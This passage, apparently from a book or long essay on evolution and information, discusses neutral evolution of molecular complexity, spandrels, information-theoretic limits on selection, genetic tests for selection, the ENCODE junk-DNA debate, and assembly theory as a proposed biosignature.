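Stoltzfus gives an example from ciliates, which are single-celled organisms. They have one set of genes for reproduction and another for everyday use, and they make the second by copying the first, cutting out unwanted stretches of DNA and joining the remaining pieces. Matching sequences at the ends of the pieces show where the joins belong, so the cell can assemble a gene correctly even if its pieces are in the wrong order, and scrambling the reproductive copy does no harm. Eight pieces can be arranged in 5,160,960 ways if we count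 the direction each one faces, and only one of these is the original order. Once a gene's pieces start to change order by chance, they will hardly ever return to the original order, and the cell can't use the gene without the machinery that unscrambles it.

In the parasites called trypanosomes, the cell's copies of some genes lack letters at thousands of places, and short molecules called guide RNAs direct their insertion. Stoltzfus points out that the guides must have existed before the letters were lost, although the system looks like it evolved to correct mistakes. A guide starts as a copy of part of a gene, so one made after the gene had lost a letter would lack that letter too, whereas one that already existed would have made the loss harmless.

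A single guide can deal with one or two dozen places. After the first loss, another loss would therefore be harmless at many places, but an insertion would undo the first loss at only one. If a guide covers 20 places and deletions are ten times as common as insertions, a second loss is 190 times as likely as a return to the original state. But the argument assumes that the enzymes for inserting letters already existed and had other functions. Stoltzfus suggests where they might have come from, but admits that his suggestion will be hard to test because the event happened only once.

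Cells probably have many spare capacities. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (2025) reports that researchers have identified about 1.3 million pairwise interactions between some 20,000 human proteins. It argues that some interactions in cells make no difference to fitness, though nobody knows how many later become indispensable. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues list many cellular structures that may have grown more complex in this way, but say that most, if not all, of these proposals are still speculative. They also think that selection can later improve something that arose neutrally.

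### The fungal pump

The best-tested case is the V-ATPase, a pump that makes compartments inside cells acidic. It includes a ring of proteins in a membrane. The ring has two kinds of protein in most organisms with complex cells, but three in fungi (Vma3, Vma11 and Vma16). The science writer Carl Zimmer explains in *Resurrecting evolution to solve an 800 million year old puzzle* that the pump fails if any of the three is missing, and that a mushroom without a working pump dies.

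Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, investigated how the third protein became necessary. They compared the sequences of 139 related proteins from living species to infer the ancestral proteins, then made genes for those ancestors and put the genes into yeast. One ancestral protein could replace either Vma3 or Vma11. It also partly restored growth in yeast that lacked both, which neither modern protein could do. Together with the ancestor of Vma16, it restored growth in yeast that lacked all three modern proteins.

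The most likely history is therefore quite simple. The gene for the versatile ancestor was duplicated by accident, and each copy then lost a different one of the surfaces with which it had gripped its neighbours. Neither copy could now fill every position in the ring, so the fungus needed both. The researchers confirmed that small changes were enough by putting one historical mutation from each line of descent into the ancestral protein. Yeast with these altered copies needed the three-part ring. (They took the ring to have six places. Later work puts the number higher, but still with only one Vma11 and one Vma16.)

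The ring is irreducibly complex in Behe's sense, because the pump can't run on any two of its present proteins. But the pump used to run on two earlier proteins, which no one could tell from the modern ring alone. The ring would probably also score higher than its ancestor on Marletto's count of parts that have to be right, although the researchers found no sign that it does anything new.

The experiment shows that the change needed no new function, but it doesn't prove that the third protein never brought any advantage. Laboratory growth is a fairly crude measure, and in a large population natural selection can act on differences too small to show up in it. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* (2020) found at least eight other duplications after which the two copies diverged in a similar way. Biologists often take such repetition as a sign that a change is useful,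 but it could also happen because these surfaces are easy to lose.

Reconstructing ancestral proteins doesn't always support the neutral explanation. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues contrast the pump with haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood and consists of four protein units. Its ancestors may have begun to form pairs without any benefit. But when pairs joined into groups of four, the units immediately began to affect one another, so that taking up one oxygen molecule made it easier to take up the next. This increase in complexity brought an improvement that selection could favour.

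Joseph Thornton, who worked on the pump, said in the University of Chicago's *Scientists use 'molecular time travel' to recreate evolution of complexity* (2012) that he expected many other molecular complexes to have a similar history. He described them as "cobbled together during evolution by tinkering, degradation, and good luck". But in the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology's *Molecular time travel* (2020), he accepts that complex eyes evolved because they see better than simple ones. The pump's neutral history explains why its ring has a third kind of protein, but not why the ring helps to pump. Throughout that history, natural selection removed any fungus whose pump failed.

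### Spandrels

A feature can also spread because it comes with something else that selection does favour. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this point in a 1979 paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. The main dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on four arches, which leave a tapering triangular space, or *spandrel*, between each neighbouring pair. Gould and Lewontin argue that these spaces result from putting a dome on arches, and that the artists made good use of them. The mosaics of the evangelists fill the spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them.

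In "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm" (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of dividing organisms into separate traits, making up a use for each one, and inventing another story whenever the first failed. One of their examples is the human chin, which they thought resulted from how different parts of the jaw grow and not from selection for a chin.

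Unlike the third protein in the pump, spandrels can spread by selection. Stoltzfus explains that a single mutation may affect several features. If it spreads because one effect is useful, its other effects spread too, even if they are slightly harmful. A statistical test might therefore correctly detect selection on a gene without showing which of the gene's effects selection favoured.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the spandrels of St Mark's were not inevitable. Builders knew other ways to fill the corners under a dome, and they may have chosen this one because it provided good surfaces for mosaics. If so, the most famous example of a by-product was at least partly chosen for its effect. Whether or not he is right, anyone who calls a feature unavoidable has to show that there were no alternatives.

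More generally, the psychologist David Buss and his colleagues argued in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (1998) that people who call something a by-product should say which adaptation it accompanies and why, so that others can test the idea. The red colour of human blood passes such a test. Haemoglobin is red when it carries oxygen, and animals without it have blood of a different colour. An octopus carries oxygen with a protein that contains copper, and its blood is blue. Some Antarctic fish have no haemoglobin, and their blood is almost colourless. The explanation of the chin similarly predicts that the chin should change whenever the relative growth of those parts of the jaw changes, even if the new chin is no more useful.

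The biologist Ernst Mayr, a defender of adaptation, argued in 1983 that biologists should first try to explain a feature by natural selection and attribute it to chance only after all such attempts had failed, since nobody can prove that something is due to chance. This rule has the same weakness as Dembski's filter, except that the favoured explanation comes first instead of last. An inventive biologist can nearly always think of another possible use for a feature, so the attempts need never end. Assuming that every feature is a by-product until someone proves otherwise would be just as bad.

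Comparing likelihoods, as Sober recommends, avoids both mistakes. Symmetry is weak evidence of selection for symmetry if mutation often produces it anyway, and interdependence is weak evidence that each part was useful when it arrived. A complicated form is much stronger evidence of selection if mutation rarely produces it and it works better than the simpler forms it came from. But to recognise such a form, biologists need to know what mutation would have produced without selection and how well the ancestors worked. For the fungal pump, they could infer this from its many living relatives. If they had found the same ring on another planet, with nothing to compare it to, they might well have concluded that all three proteins were there because three work better than two.

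## What selection writes into a genome

In the unmanaged flock on the hillside, cold winters favour gene variants that go with thick fleeces. Someone who had never visited the place could in principle learn something about its winters from the flock's DNA.

Suppose one sheep in 1,024 carries a variant that doubles its number of offspring, and that lambs always take after the parent who carries it or lacks it (a simplification that ignores sex). The odds that a sheep picked at random is a carrier then double every generation. They start at 1 to 1,023, are about even after ten generations, and reach about 1,000 to 1 after twenty. Once the variant has replaced its rival, its frequency has gone from p = 1/1,024 to 1, and the flock's genes have recorded

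log₂(1/p) = log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits

about which variant reproduces better on that hillside. Nine of the ten bits come in the first ten generations, while the frequency rises to a half.

This is the same quantity as bits of optimisation, with chance alone as the baseline. A variant that makes no difference to reproduction can still take over by luck, with a probability equal to its starting frequency, here 1 in 1,024. Selection would add the full 10 bits only if it made the takeover certain, which it rarely does. A new variant with a 5% advantage spreads only about one time in ten, and it usually disappears early because its first few carriers die for unrelated reasons. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) gives a formula by which selection on a single new copy of such a variant in a population of 1,024 adds about half a bit on average.

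These doubling odds grow by the same factor as the odds that a coin is biased after it lands heads twenty times in a row. *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (Campbell, 2016) argues that this is not a coincidence. A variant's frequency after selection is its old frequency multiplied by its number of offspring and divided by the population's average. This has the form of Bayes' theorem, with frequency in place of the prior and fitness in place of the likelihood. Francis Galton built a device for a lecture in 1877 that illustrated natural selection with beads falling past a shaped partition, and statisticians now use it to illustrate Bayes' theorem. Campbell concludes that natural selection is literally a form of inference. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank, whose equations Campbell uses, considers this an analogy that has not helped anyone understand selection. The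 equations match, but they leave out mutation and luck, and the match doesn't imply that the flock has beliefs.

Small advantages can add up to a great deal of information. Peliti (2019), in *Evolution and Probability*, imagines an eye that takes 1,000 steps to evolve, each a choice between a right and a wrong turn. Random choices would all be right once in 2^1000 attempts. Suppose instead that each right turn brings 2% more offspring, and 100 generations pass before the next step. About 88% of the population is then on the right path each time, and after 100,000 generations most of its members have ancestors who took every right turn. The population has gained 1,000 bits of information, or a hundredth of a bit per generation. The calculation uses averages, though, and in Peliti's group of 100 individuals the better path would sometimes die out by chance. It also assumes that half the population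 tries the right turn at every step.

### Is there a speed limit?

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, connected the information gained to the price a population pays for it. While a better variant is spreading, everyone without it reproduces less than the carriers do. If the variant has a small advantage s and a frequency x, the population falls short of what it could achieve by s(1 − x) per generation. This shortfall is the *substitutional load*. Meanwhile the frequency rises by sx(1 − x) per generation, so each small rise dx costs dx/x. Adding up the costs from p to 1 gives

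total cost = ln(1/p)

The total doesn't depend on the size of the advantage, because a stronger advantage imposes a larger load per generation but for fewer generations. If p is 1/1,024, the total is about 6.9, so the population loses potential offspring equal to about seven times its own size. ln(1/p) is the information, log₂(1/p), in different units, so each unit of load corresponds to about 1.44 bits. Kimura took a load of 0.199 per generation as standard, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that the ancestors of higher animals had accumulated about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

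A quicker argument gives a limit of this size. If two parents have 16 children and only two of them survive to breed, selection has kept one in eight, which is 3 bits. Yudkowsky (2007) used this reasoning in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* to argue that a mammal population can gain at most about 1 bit per generation. Robert Worden had argued in *A speed limit for evolution* (1995) that the usual rate is a small fraction of a bit, even in species that reproduce sexually.

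The physicist David MacKay disagreed about the effect of sexual reproduction. In the model in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), each of G genes is either good or bad, fitness is the number of good ones, and the less fit half of the offspring die. The population gains about 1 bit per generation without sex and on the order of the square root of G bits with it.

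To see why, suppose there are 10,000 genes and each animal has about 5,000 good ones, with a standard deviation of about 50. The better half of the animals then have about 40 more good genes than average. If they mate at random, their offspring keep the higher average, and mixing the parents' genes restores the variation, so the next generation can make a similar gain. All 10,000 genes can become good within a few hundred generations, at an average of tens of bits per generation. Without sex, offspring are copies of one parent apart from new mutations, so selection soon has little variation left to work on.

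Worden replied that the model has no bearing on real organisms, because it assumes that a good gene adds the same amount to fitness whatever the other genes are. This is a serious criticism of the square-root figure, since genes often affect one another. But the argument about the 16 children still fails, because it counts survival or death as a single outcome for the whole population, when each individual has its own.

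Hledík and colleagues derive a more general limit. They ask how differently evolution would turn out, over many imaginary repetitions, with and without selection. If ψ(u) is the probability of outcome u with selection and φ(u) is its probability without, the information is

D = Σ ψ(u) log₂[ψ(u) / φ(u)]

Suppose selection always puts particular letters at n places in the DNA and leaves the rest to chance. Then D is 2n bits, because each letter is one of four. An outcome can also be a trait or the population's mix of genes. The information in a trait can't exceed the information in the genome, which can't exceed the information in the population's mix of genes.

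They prove that the population's information can grow by at most kNC bits per generation, where N is the number of individuals and C measures how unequal their chances of reproducing are. The factor k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents. The proof assumes a constant population size and standard models of reproduction, but not that genes act independently.

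The factor N makes the limit far looser than Kimura's, but populations come close to it only when selection on each gene is weak. At the other extreme, if only the one carrier of a new variant may breed in a population of 1,024, the variant takes over in a single generation and adds 10 bits. C is also 10, so the limit is 10,240 bits. Most of the selection went into making the takeover fast, and that speed leaves no mark on the final genome. Hledík and colleagues say this is why Kimura and Worden, who left chance out of their calculations, arrived at much stricter limits.

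With plausible numbers for human ancestors, the new limit would allow 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt this happened, because some selection was surely strong and changing conditions would have reversed some of its effects. The limit is too loose to show how fast evolution went, but it removes a supposed mathematical reason for thinking it must have been slow.

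### Keeping what selection has written

Mutation constantly damages the genetic information that selection has built up, and Yudkowsky also argues in his post that this limits how much can survive. A mutation with a 0.01% chance of killing its carrier will spread to about 10,000 individuals before it causes a death, while a lethal one kills its first carrier. So in the long run each harmful mutation causes one death, however mild it is. If copying introduces one error per 100 million letters, and selection can remove about one mutation per individual, then selection can maintain about 100 million letters. That is 25 megabytes, or about 3% of the human genome.

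Yudkowsky's simulation to check this didn't give the expected result. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote it and found that the amount a population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains the result with the same square root as in MacKay's model. If the animals carry N harmful mutations on average and mate at random, the better and worse halves of the population differ by about √N, so removing the worse half removes that many at once. One death can therefore remove many mutations. With one error per 100 million letters, the inverse square would allow about 10^16 letters, millions of times more than the human genome contains. Yudkowsky advised readers not to cite his calculation, though he still thought most of the genome was junk.

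Hledík and colleagues simulated a case where information is spread this widely. Each of 40 individuals has 1,000 genes, every gene comes in a helpful or an unhelpful version, and each helpful version increases fitness by 1%. In the long run, each gene holds only 0.088 bits, so the helpful version is present about 67% of the time instead of 50%. Nobody would infer selection from one such gene. But all 1,000 together hold about 88 bits, like getting around 670 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, and maintaining them takes very small differences in fitness. Weak selection needs sex to be this efficient, because asexual animals pass on their good and bad genes together. How much information a population can maintain with given differences in fitness is still an open problem.

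### Information about what?

The physicist Christoph Adami holds that the information in a genome is information about the environment. He counts 2 bits at a place in the DNA where every individual in a well-adapted population has the same letter, 1 bit where two letters are equally common, and none where all four are. A letter counts as information because individuals with other letters do worse in that environment, so the same DNA can carry less information somewhere else. For example, sheep's genes for thick fleeces carry less information about a warm valley than about the cold place where the sheep evolved.

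In the simulations described in *Evolution of Complex Modular Biological Networks*, genomes began with about 72 bits of information about their artificial environment and gained more as they evolved. They also grew from 2,000 units to nearly the maximum of 60,000, but a longer genome does not necessarily contain more information, because the added units may be random.

*The meaning of biological information* uses a similar measure to compare related sequences. It measures how much less they vary than they could, and treats the least variable places as the most meaningful. This works on real genomes, but sequences can also be alike because they share a recent ancestor. Sheep in a flock descended from a single pair will have nearly the same DNA, and most of the places where they agree will reflect that shared ancestry rather than selection by their environment.

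The environment also has to include the cell, as well as the animal's surroundings. Some stretches of DNA, called *transposons*, spread by copying themselves to other places in the genome. Selection can favour a transposon that copies itself well even if it harms the animal, and the transposon's DNA then contains information about how to exploit a cell.

The amount of information in a genome also differs from the amount of DNA that matters, a point the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Suppose a program grows mostly by random additions and copying, and someone can correct only K of its bits. In one sense the program contains at most K bits of meaningful information, yet every line might do something. Similarly, when a gene is duplicated and the two copies take on different jobs, an animal may need twice as many DNA letters as before, although describing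 the second copy takes little more than "repeat, with these changes".

### Detecting selection without watching it

Nobody has records of past frequencies for most variants, so biologists compare DNA with what a neutral model predicts. Cells read a gene's letters in groups of three, and the 64 possible groups stand for only a stop signal and the 20 amino acids that proteins are built from. Some mutations therefore change a protein and others are *silent*. Both kinds arise from the same copying errors in the same gene, but selection acts mostly on those that change the protein, so the silent ones provide a baseline.

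A gene might have 600 places where a mutation would change the protein and 200 where it would be silent. If two species differ at 12 of the first kind and 20 of the second, the rates are 2% and 10%, and their ratio is 0.2. If silent changes are neutral and selection favoured none of the others, it has removed about four in five of the protein-changing mutations. We would expect a ratio near 1 if the protein didn't matter, and a ratio well above 1 is evidence that selection favoured change. But the ratio is an average over the gene, so it would still be low if selection favoured change at five places and prevented it at hundreds.

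John McDonald and Martin Kreitman found a way round this in *Adaptive protein evolution at the Adh locus in Drosophila* (1991). They examined the gene for an enzyme that breaks down alcohol in three species of fruit fly, and counted the differences between species separately from the variation within them:

| | Fixed differences between species | Variable places within species |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-changing | 7 | 2 |
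| Silent | 17 | 42 |

If all these changes were neutral, the proportions in the two columns should be about the same, because a difference between species would just be an old variant that had spread to every fly in one of them. Seriously harmful mutations would be missing from both columns. But there was only about one protein-changing variant for every 21 silent ones within species, and one protein-changing difference for every 2.4 silent ones between species. With 17 silent differences, the neutral model predicts about 0.8 protein-changing differences, and the flies had seven. A useful mutation usually spreads too quickly to be seen as a variant within a species, but it remains as a difference between species. So selection probably favoured about six of the seven. The test doesn't identify which six, or what the flies gained from them.

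The other main method is to look for DNA that has changed less than expected. Mammals share many old transposon copies that no longer do anything, and these accumulate mutations at roughly the neutral rate. If another stretch of DNA has changed much less over the same period, selection has probably been removing mutations from it. The method works for DNA that doesn't code for proteins, and it becomes more sensitive as biologists compare more species.

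Conservation can be clear evidence of selection without showing what selection conserved the DNA for. Biologists had to delete ultraconserved elements, which are stretches of DNA that are identical in humans, mice and rats, to find out what any of them did. In *Deletion of ultraconserved elements yields viable mice* (2007), Nadav Ahituv and colleagues removed four of these elements, and the mice lived and bred normally. In 2018 Diane Dickel and colleagues reported that mice without some other ultraconserved elements were also viable but had abnormal brains.

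### What looks like selection

Any of these tests can mislead if the neutral model leaves out something that happened, often population growth. In a small population, slightly harmful changes to proteins can take over by chance. If the population later grows, selection becomes better at keeping such changes rare. The species then has many old protein-changing differences from its relatives but few new ones, which is the pattern in the fruit-fly table. Growth also leaves many rare variants throughout the genome, because a large population produces many new mutations that have had no time to become common. A favourable variant that has just swept through a population leaves a similar excess near its own gene, because it carries neighbouring DNA with it and wipes out the older variation there. Biologists tell the two apart by comparing the region with the rest of the genome, because growth affects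 all of it.

*Biased gene conversion* is harder to spot because it can be confined to a small region. When cells make eggs and sperm, they pair up matching chromosomes and exchange pieces. If the two versions differ at some letter, the cell repairs the mismatch to G or C slightly more often than to A or T. Variants with G or C therefore spread as though they were beneficial, even if they have no effect or are slightly harmful.

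Nicolas Galtier and Laurent Duret describe a gene called Fxy in *Adaptation or biased gene conversion?* (2007). In the house mouse, one end of this gene has moved into a part of the chromosome where exchanges are very frequent. That end then changed rapidly, and the protein changed with it. Almost all the changes were from A or T to G or C, and there is no reason why a better protein should need only those. The repair process favoured G and C regardless of what the protein did. Anyone who used the standard tests without knowing about this bias would have concluded that strong natural selection had produced the new protein.

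### Is most of the human genome functional?

In 2012 the ENCODE Project Consortium, a large collaboration that maps the activity of human DNA, reported biochemical functions for about 80% of the genome in *An integrated encyclopedia of DNA elements in the human genome*. Many newspapers announced the end of "junk DNA". The figure included any DNA that took part in at least one relevant biochemical event, such as being copied into RNA or bound by a protein, in at least one of 147 cell types.

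*On the immortality of television sets* (2013), by Dan Graur and colleagues, attacked the claim, and much of the argument was about the word "function". In *Functions* (1973), the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing is whatever it does that explains why it is there. The heart is there because it pumps blood, so pumping is its function. It also makes a thumping sound, but that isn't why animals have hearts.

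Wright's definition counts too many effects as functions. In a counterexample by the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a scientist notices that a hose is leaking gas, but the gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The leak continues because it knocked him out, but nobody would call knocking him out its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid this problem by tying function to a history of selection or copying. On Neander's account, the function of a trait is its *selected effect*, the effect for which natural selection favoured the trait in the organism's ancestors.

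Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) defines a part's function without reference to its history. On this account, a part's function is its *causal role*, which is its contribution to some ability of a larger system that we want to explain. The heart's pumping is a function because it helps to explain how blood circulates, and it would be one even if hearts had appeared yesterday. The heart's thumping can also be a function if we want to explain how doctors detect heart disease.

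Each account has an awkward consequence. A new mutation that saves an animal's life has no selected effect until selection has acted on it, though it plainly has a causal role. Causal roles depend on which system and ability we choose to study, so even rain has one in the growth of a forest. The third protein in the ring of the fungal pump is a less clear case. It spread without any known advantage, but selection now removes fungi that lack it, so it has a selected effect if recent selection counts.

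ENCODE's 80% figure fits neither Cummins's sense of function nor Neander's, so the dispute can't be resolved by saying that ENCODE used the first and its critics the second. If a protein binds to a stretch of DNA and changes nothing else, the binding doesn't contribute to any ability of the cell that anyone wants to explain, as Cummins's account requires. ENCODE had measured activity, which is at most a reason to look for a causal role. Some of its leading members, including Manolis Kellis, accepted in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (2014) that biochemical activity, conservation and experiments that alter the DNA give different results, and that biologists need all three.

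The 80% figure lacked a baseline for how much activity there would be in DNA that selection had never shaped. In 2013 the geneticist Sean Eddy suggested measuring this by putting random DNA into cells. Researchers have since done something close to this, with mixed results. Ishika Luthra and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory activity is the default DNA state in eukaryotes*, found that yeast cells copied more than 99% of such DNA into RNA. Computer models of human cells also predicted a good deal of activity in scrambled sequences. But when Brendan Camellato and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, reversed the sequence of a human gene and its surroundings, the resulting DNA was active in yeast and completely inactive in mouse stem cells. Activity alone is therefore hardly evidence of selection in yeast. It may be better evidence in mammals, although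 one reversed region in one type of mouse cell is a small sample.

Comparing genome sizes across species is a simpler check. A lungfish has around 40 times as much DNA as a human, and a pufferfish has about an eighth as much. If nearly all human DNA is necessary, we have to explain why a pufferfish needs so little, or what a lungfish does with the extra DNA. The biologist Ford Doolittle made this argument in *Is junk DNA bunk?* (2013).

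### The argument from mutational load

Graur also argued that humans could not survive the harmful mutations that a mostly functional genome would produce. A child is born with about 70 new mutations. If 80% of the genome is functional, about 56 of them fall in functional DNA. If one in ten of those is harmful, each child has 5.6 new harmful mutations. If harmful mutations reduce fitness independently of one another, a population's average fitness settles at e^(−5.6), or about 1/270, of the fitness of someone with none. Each couple would then need about 540 children for two to survive and breed. If 8% of the genome is functional, they would need 3.5. Graur used a calculation of this kind in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2017) to conclude that no more than 25% of the genome can be functional.

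The argument's weak point is its comparison with someone who has no harmful mutations, because such a person is extremely unlikely ever to exist, as Benjamin Galeota-Sprung, Paul Sniegowski and Warren Ewens point out in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020). If each mutation reduces fitness by 1%, people in the example above carry about 560 of them on average, and nearly everyone has between 500 and 630. By their formula, even the fittest person in a population of a billion would have only about three times as many children as average. They conclude that load probably doesn't limit the functional fraction very much. This seems right and agrees with the finding that weak selection can maintain a great deal of information efficiently. Their conclusion means the 80% figure is still possible, but it isn't evidence for that figure.

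The best estimates therefore still come from conservation. In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (2014), Chris Rands and colleagues allowed for changes in functional DNA over time. Only 2.2% of the genome has been under selection in both humans and mice since their lineages separated, but closer relatives share more such DNA, and from this trend the team estimated that selection now preserves 8.2% of ours. The Zoonomia Project compared 240 mammals in 2023 and found that at least 10.7% of the human genome has changed less than the neutral model predicts. That is 332 million letters, more than three times the maximum that Yudkowsky had calculated and withdrawn. ENCODE's 2020 list of DNA elements that probably regulate genes covers 7.9% of the genome.

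So if functional DNA means DNA that selection preserves letter by letter, the functional share of the human genome is probably closer to a tenth than to four fifths. *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms* likewise treats much of the copying of human DNA into RNA as probably accidental. But a test based on conservation can miss DNA whose function is recent, and DNA whose length matters but whose sequence doesn't, such as a spacer between two genes.

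Hledík and colleagues suggest asking how much information the genome contains instead of what fraction of it is functional. The conserved tenth probably holds less than 2 bits per letter, because other sequences would often do the same job. The other nine tenths could hold considerable information in total if selection very slightly favours some letters over others across millions of places, as it may for traits like height that depend on many genes. Nobody has measured how much, and it would be hard to detect with the usual tests, which are designed to detect clear effects at particular places.

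## Two tests on found objects: complex molecules and stone flakes

Genetic tests for selection all compare a stretch of DNA with something else, such as the same gene in another species. A chemist studying an unfamiliar molecule that a probe found on one of Saturn's moons would have nothing to compare it with, and an archaeologist with one chipped flint from a gravel pit may not have much. Both would like to find a feature that only life, or only a toolmaker, can give an object. Chemists have recently proposed one for molecules. Archaeologists have argued for well over a century about how to recognise stones that people have worked, and some of their mistakes are relevant to the chemists' proposal.

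### Counting steps and copies

The proposal comes from *assembly theory*, which the chemist Leroy Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker have developed with their colleagues. It measures an object by its *assembly index*, the smallest number of joining steps that builds it from basic parts when parts already built can be reused. Take the word BANANA, with single letters as the basic parts:

1. Join A and N to make AN.
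2. Join AN to another AN to make ANAN.
3. Add B at the front to make BANAN.
4. Add A at the end to make BANANA.

No route is shorter, so the index is 4. PLANET also has six letters, but nothing in it repeats, so it takes five steps. A row of 1,024 As takes only ten steps, because each step can double the length. A very large object can therefore have a low index if it is repetitive enough.

For molecules, the basic parts are the bonds between atoms other than hydrogen. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) gives an index of 7 for asparagine and 12 for tryptophan, two of the amino acids in proteins, and 21 for ATP, which carries energy around cells. The index counts the steps in the shortest imaginable route, whether or not a chemist or a cell could carry them out, so a molecule may be much harder to make than its index suggests.

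A high index alone is not evidence of selection. A monkey that types 28 characters at random will nearly always produce a string with a high index, because random strings contain few repeats to reuse. Typing the same 28 characters again would be far more surprising, since with 27 keys it is as unlikely as typing Dawkins's weasel sentence at the first attempt. Looking for repeats also avoids the problem of invented targets, because the first copy sets the target for the second and nobody has to say what is special about the string.

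Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, combine steps and copies in a quantity they call *assembly*:

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N_T

The sum runs over the different kinds of object in a sample. For each kind, aᵢ is the assembly index and nᵢ is the number of copies. N_T is the total number of objects, and e is about 2.718. Suppose a sample of 100 objects includes fifty copies of something with an index of 3 and two copies of something with an index of 15. The fifty simple objects contribute about 10 to the total, and the two complex ones about 32,700. An object that occurs only once contributes nothing, however complex it is.

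Sharma and colleagues define A as the total amount of selection needed to produce the sample. They support this definition by comparing how fast new kinds of molecule form with how fast existing kinds get copied. If new kinds form much faster, the result is a tar of countless different molecules, with too few of any one kind to identify. If copying is much faster, a few simple molecules use up all the material. Complex molecules can become common only if the two rates are similar and the process favours some combinations over others.

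But "selection" means less here than it does in biology. In one of their simulations, a program joins chains of identical units end to end. One version joins two chains at random, and the other always uses the newest chain. The second version reached longer chains while making a smaller share of the possible intermediate ones, which Sharma and colleagues treat as the signature of selection. The program favoured chains only for being new, however, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model differences in function. *Assembly Theory*, a sympathetic assessment, points out that the theory makes no assumption about what is being selected or how, and that it almost certainly won't help measure selective pressures in the wild. So even if A works as intended, a high value shows only that something made the same complicated thing repeatedly.

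### A threshold for life

Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, proposed that only life, including its technology, can make detectable amounts of molecules with an index above a certain value. They first estimated this value using three million computer-generated trees of possible joining steps. At each branching point, some steps could be up to 10,000 times as likely as others. They concluded that a particular molecule with an index between 15 and 20 would form by chance about once in 10^23 molecules, roughly the number in a teaspoonful of water.

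To test this on real samples, they needed a way to estimate the index of a molecule of unknown structure. They used a tandem mass spectrometer, a machine that picks out molecules of one mass, breaks them up and records the masses of the fragments. A molecule with few repeated parts should break into many different fragments. For more than 100 known molecules, the number of different fragments correlated with the calculated index at 0.89. The machine also needs about 10,000 identical molecules to register anything, so whatever it detects has a high copy number.

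The biological samples included bacteria, yeast, seawater, home-brewed beer, Scotch whisky and Taxol, a cancer drug found in yew bark. The non-biological samples included extracts of quartz and granite, and the products of laboratory experiments that imitate chemistry on the early Earth. The team also tested coal, burnt yeast and a few samples whose identity they didn't know, one of which came from the Murchison meteorite. Only samples from living things gave values above about 15, though some of these, including sediment from a bay and some of the whisky, stayed below it. Marshall and colleagues accept that the test will miss some life, but hold that every molecule above the threshold comes from life or technology.

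This is a strong claim to base on so few non-biological samples. Suppose there were ten, all from unrelated sources, and a quarter of all lifeless sources could exceed the threshold. There would still be a 6% chance that none of the ten would exceed it. That calculation also assumes a random sample of all lifeless chemistry, while Marshall and colleagues had to use what was available on Earth.

Robert Hazen, the mineralogist who helped to develop functional information, looked for exceptions among minerals. An entire crystal has no assembly index, since it repeats indefinitely and doesn't consist of separate copies. But some minerals contain clusters of atoms that probably form as separate units in water and then get built into the crystal. Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, worked out the shortest routes they could find to several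 of these clusters:

| Cluster from | Method of the 2021 study | Stricter method |
|---|---|---|
| Tourmaline | 14 | 11 |
| Vanarsite | 16 | 11 |
| Paddlewheelite | 17 | 13 |
| Ewingite | 20 | 18 |
| Ilmajokite | 21 | 18 |

The two methods differ mainly in whether they count the first bond of each new part as a step. Marshall and colleagues set their threshold with the method that counts it, and Hazen and colleagues suggest that the threshold would be about 13 or 14 with the other method. The clusters from ewingite and ilmajokite exceed the threshold with either method. The ilmajokite cluster has the same index as ATP when the first bond is counted.

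These examples may not be entirely free of life's influence. Ewingite needs oxygen to form, and Earth's oxygen comes from photosynthesis, although Hazen and colleagues argue that a planet could acquire an oxygen-rich surface without life. Their paper presents ilmajokite as free of any biological influence, but they later accepted that their own earlier work had classed it, like ewingite, as "biologically mediated" because of the role of oxygen. Even so, no organism builds the clusters, and it would be odd to count rust as a product of selection because photosynthesis supplied the oxygen. Ewingite's exact structure is also uncertain, and on one reading its stricter index falls to 16.

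### Which molecules count?

Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024) reply in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life* that the threshold applies only to organic molecules held together by covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. They expect a threshold for minerals too, but not necessarily the same one. They also object that Hazen and colleagues calculated the indices instead of measuring them. The clusters carry a large electric charge and keep changing what they bind to in solution, so in their view nobody can count identical copies.

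Hazen and colleagues answered in *Reply to ‘Experimental measurement of assembly indices’* (2024) that the bonds in their clusters are largely covalent, and that chemists do study such clusters as separate units in solution. The minerals form crystals up to a millimetre across, which suggests at least a billion copies of each cluster. The calculated routes are also minimums, so the true indices could be higher but not lower.

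The complaint about calculation seems weak, because the measurements depend on calculations too. A mass spectrometer doesn't count joining steps, so Marshall and colleagues converted the number of fragments into an index by using molecules whose indices they had calculated. The question of copies is more serious, and an experiment could settle it.

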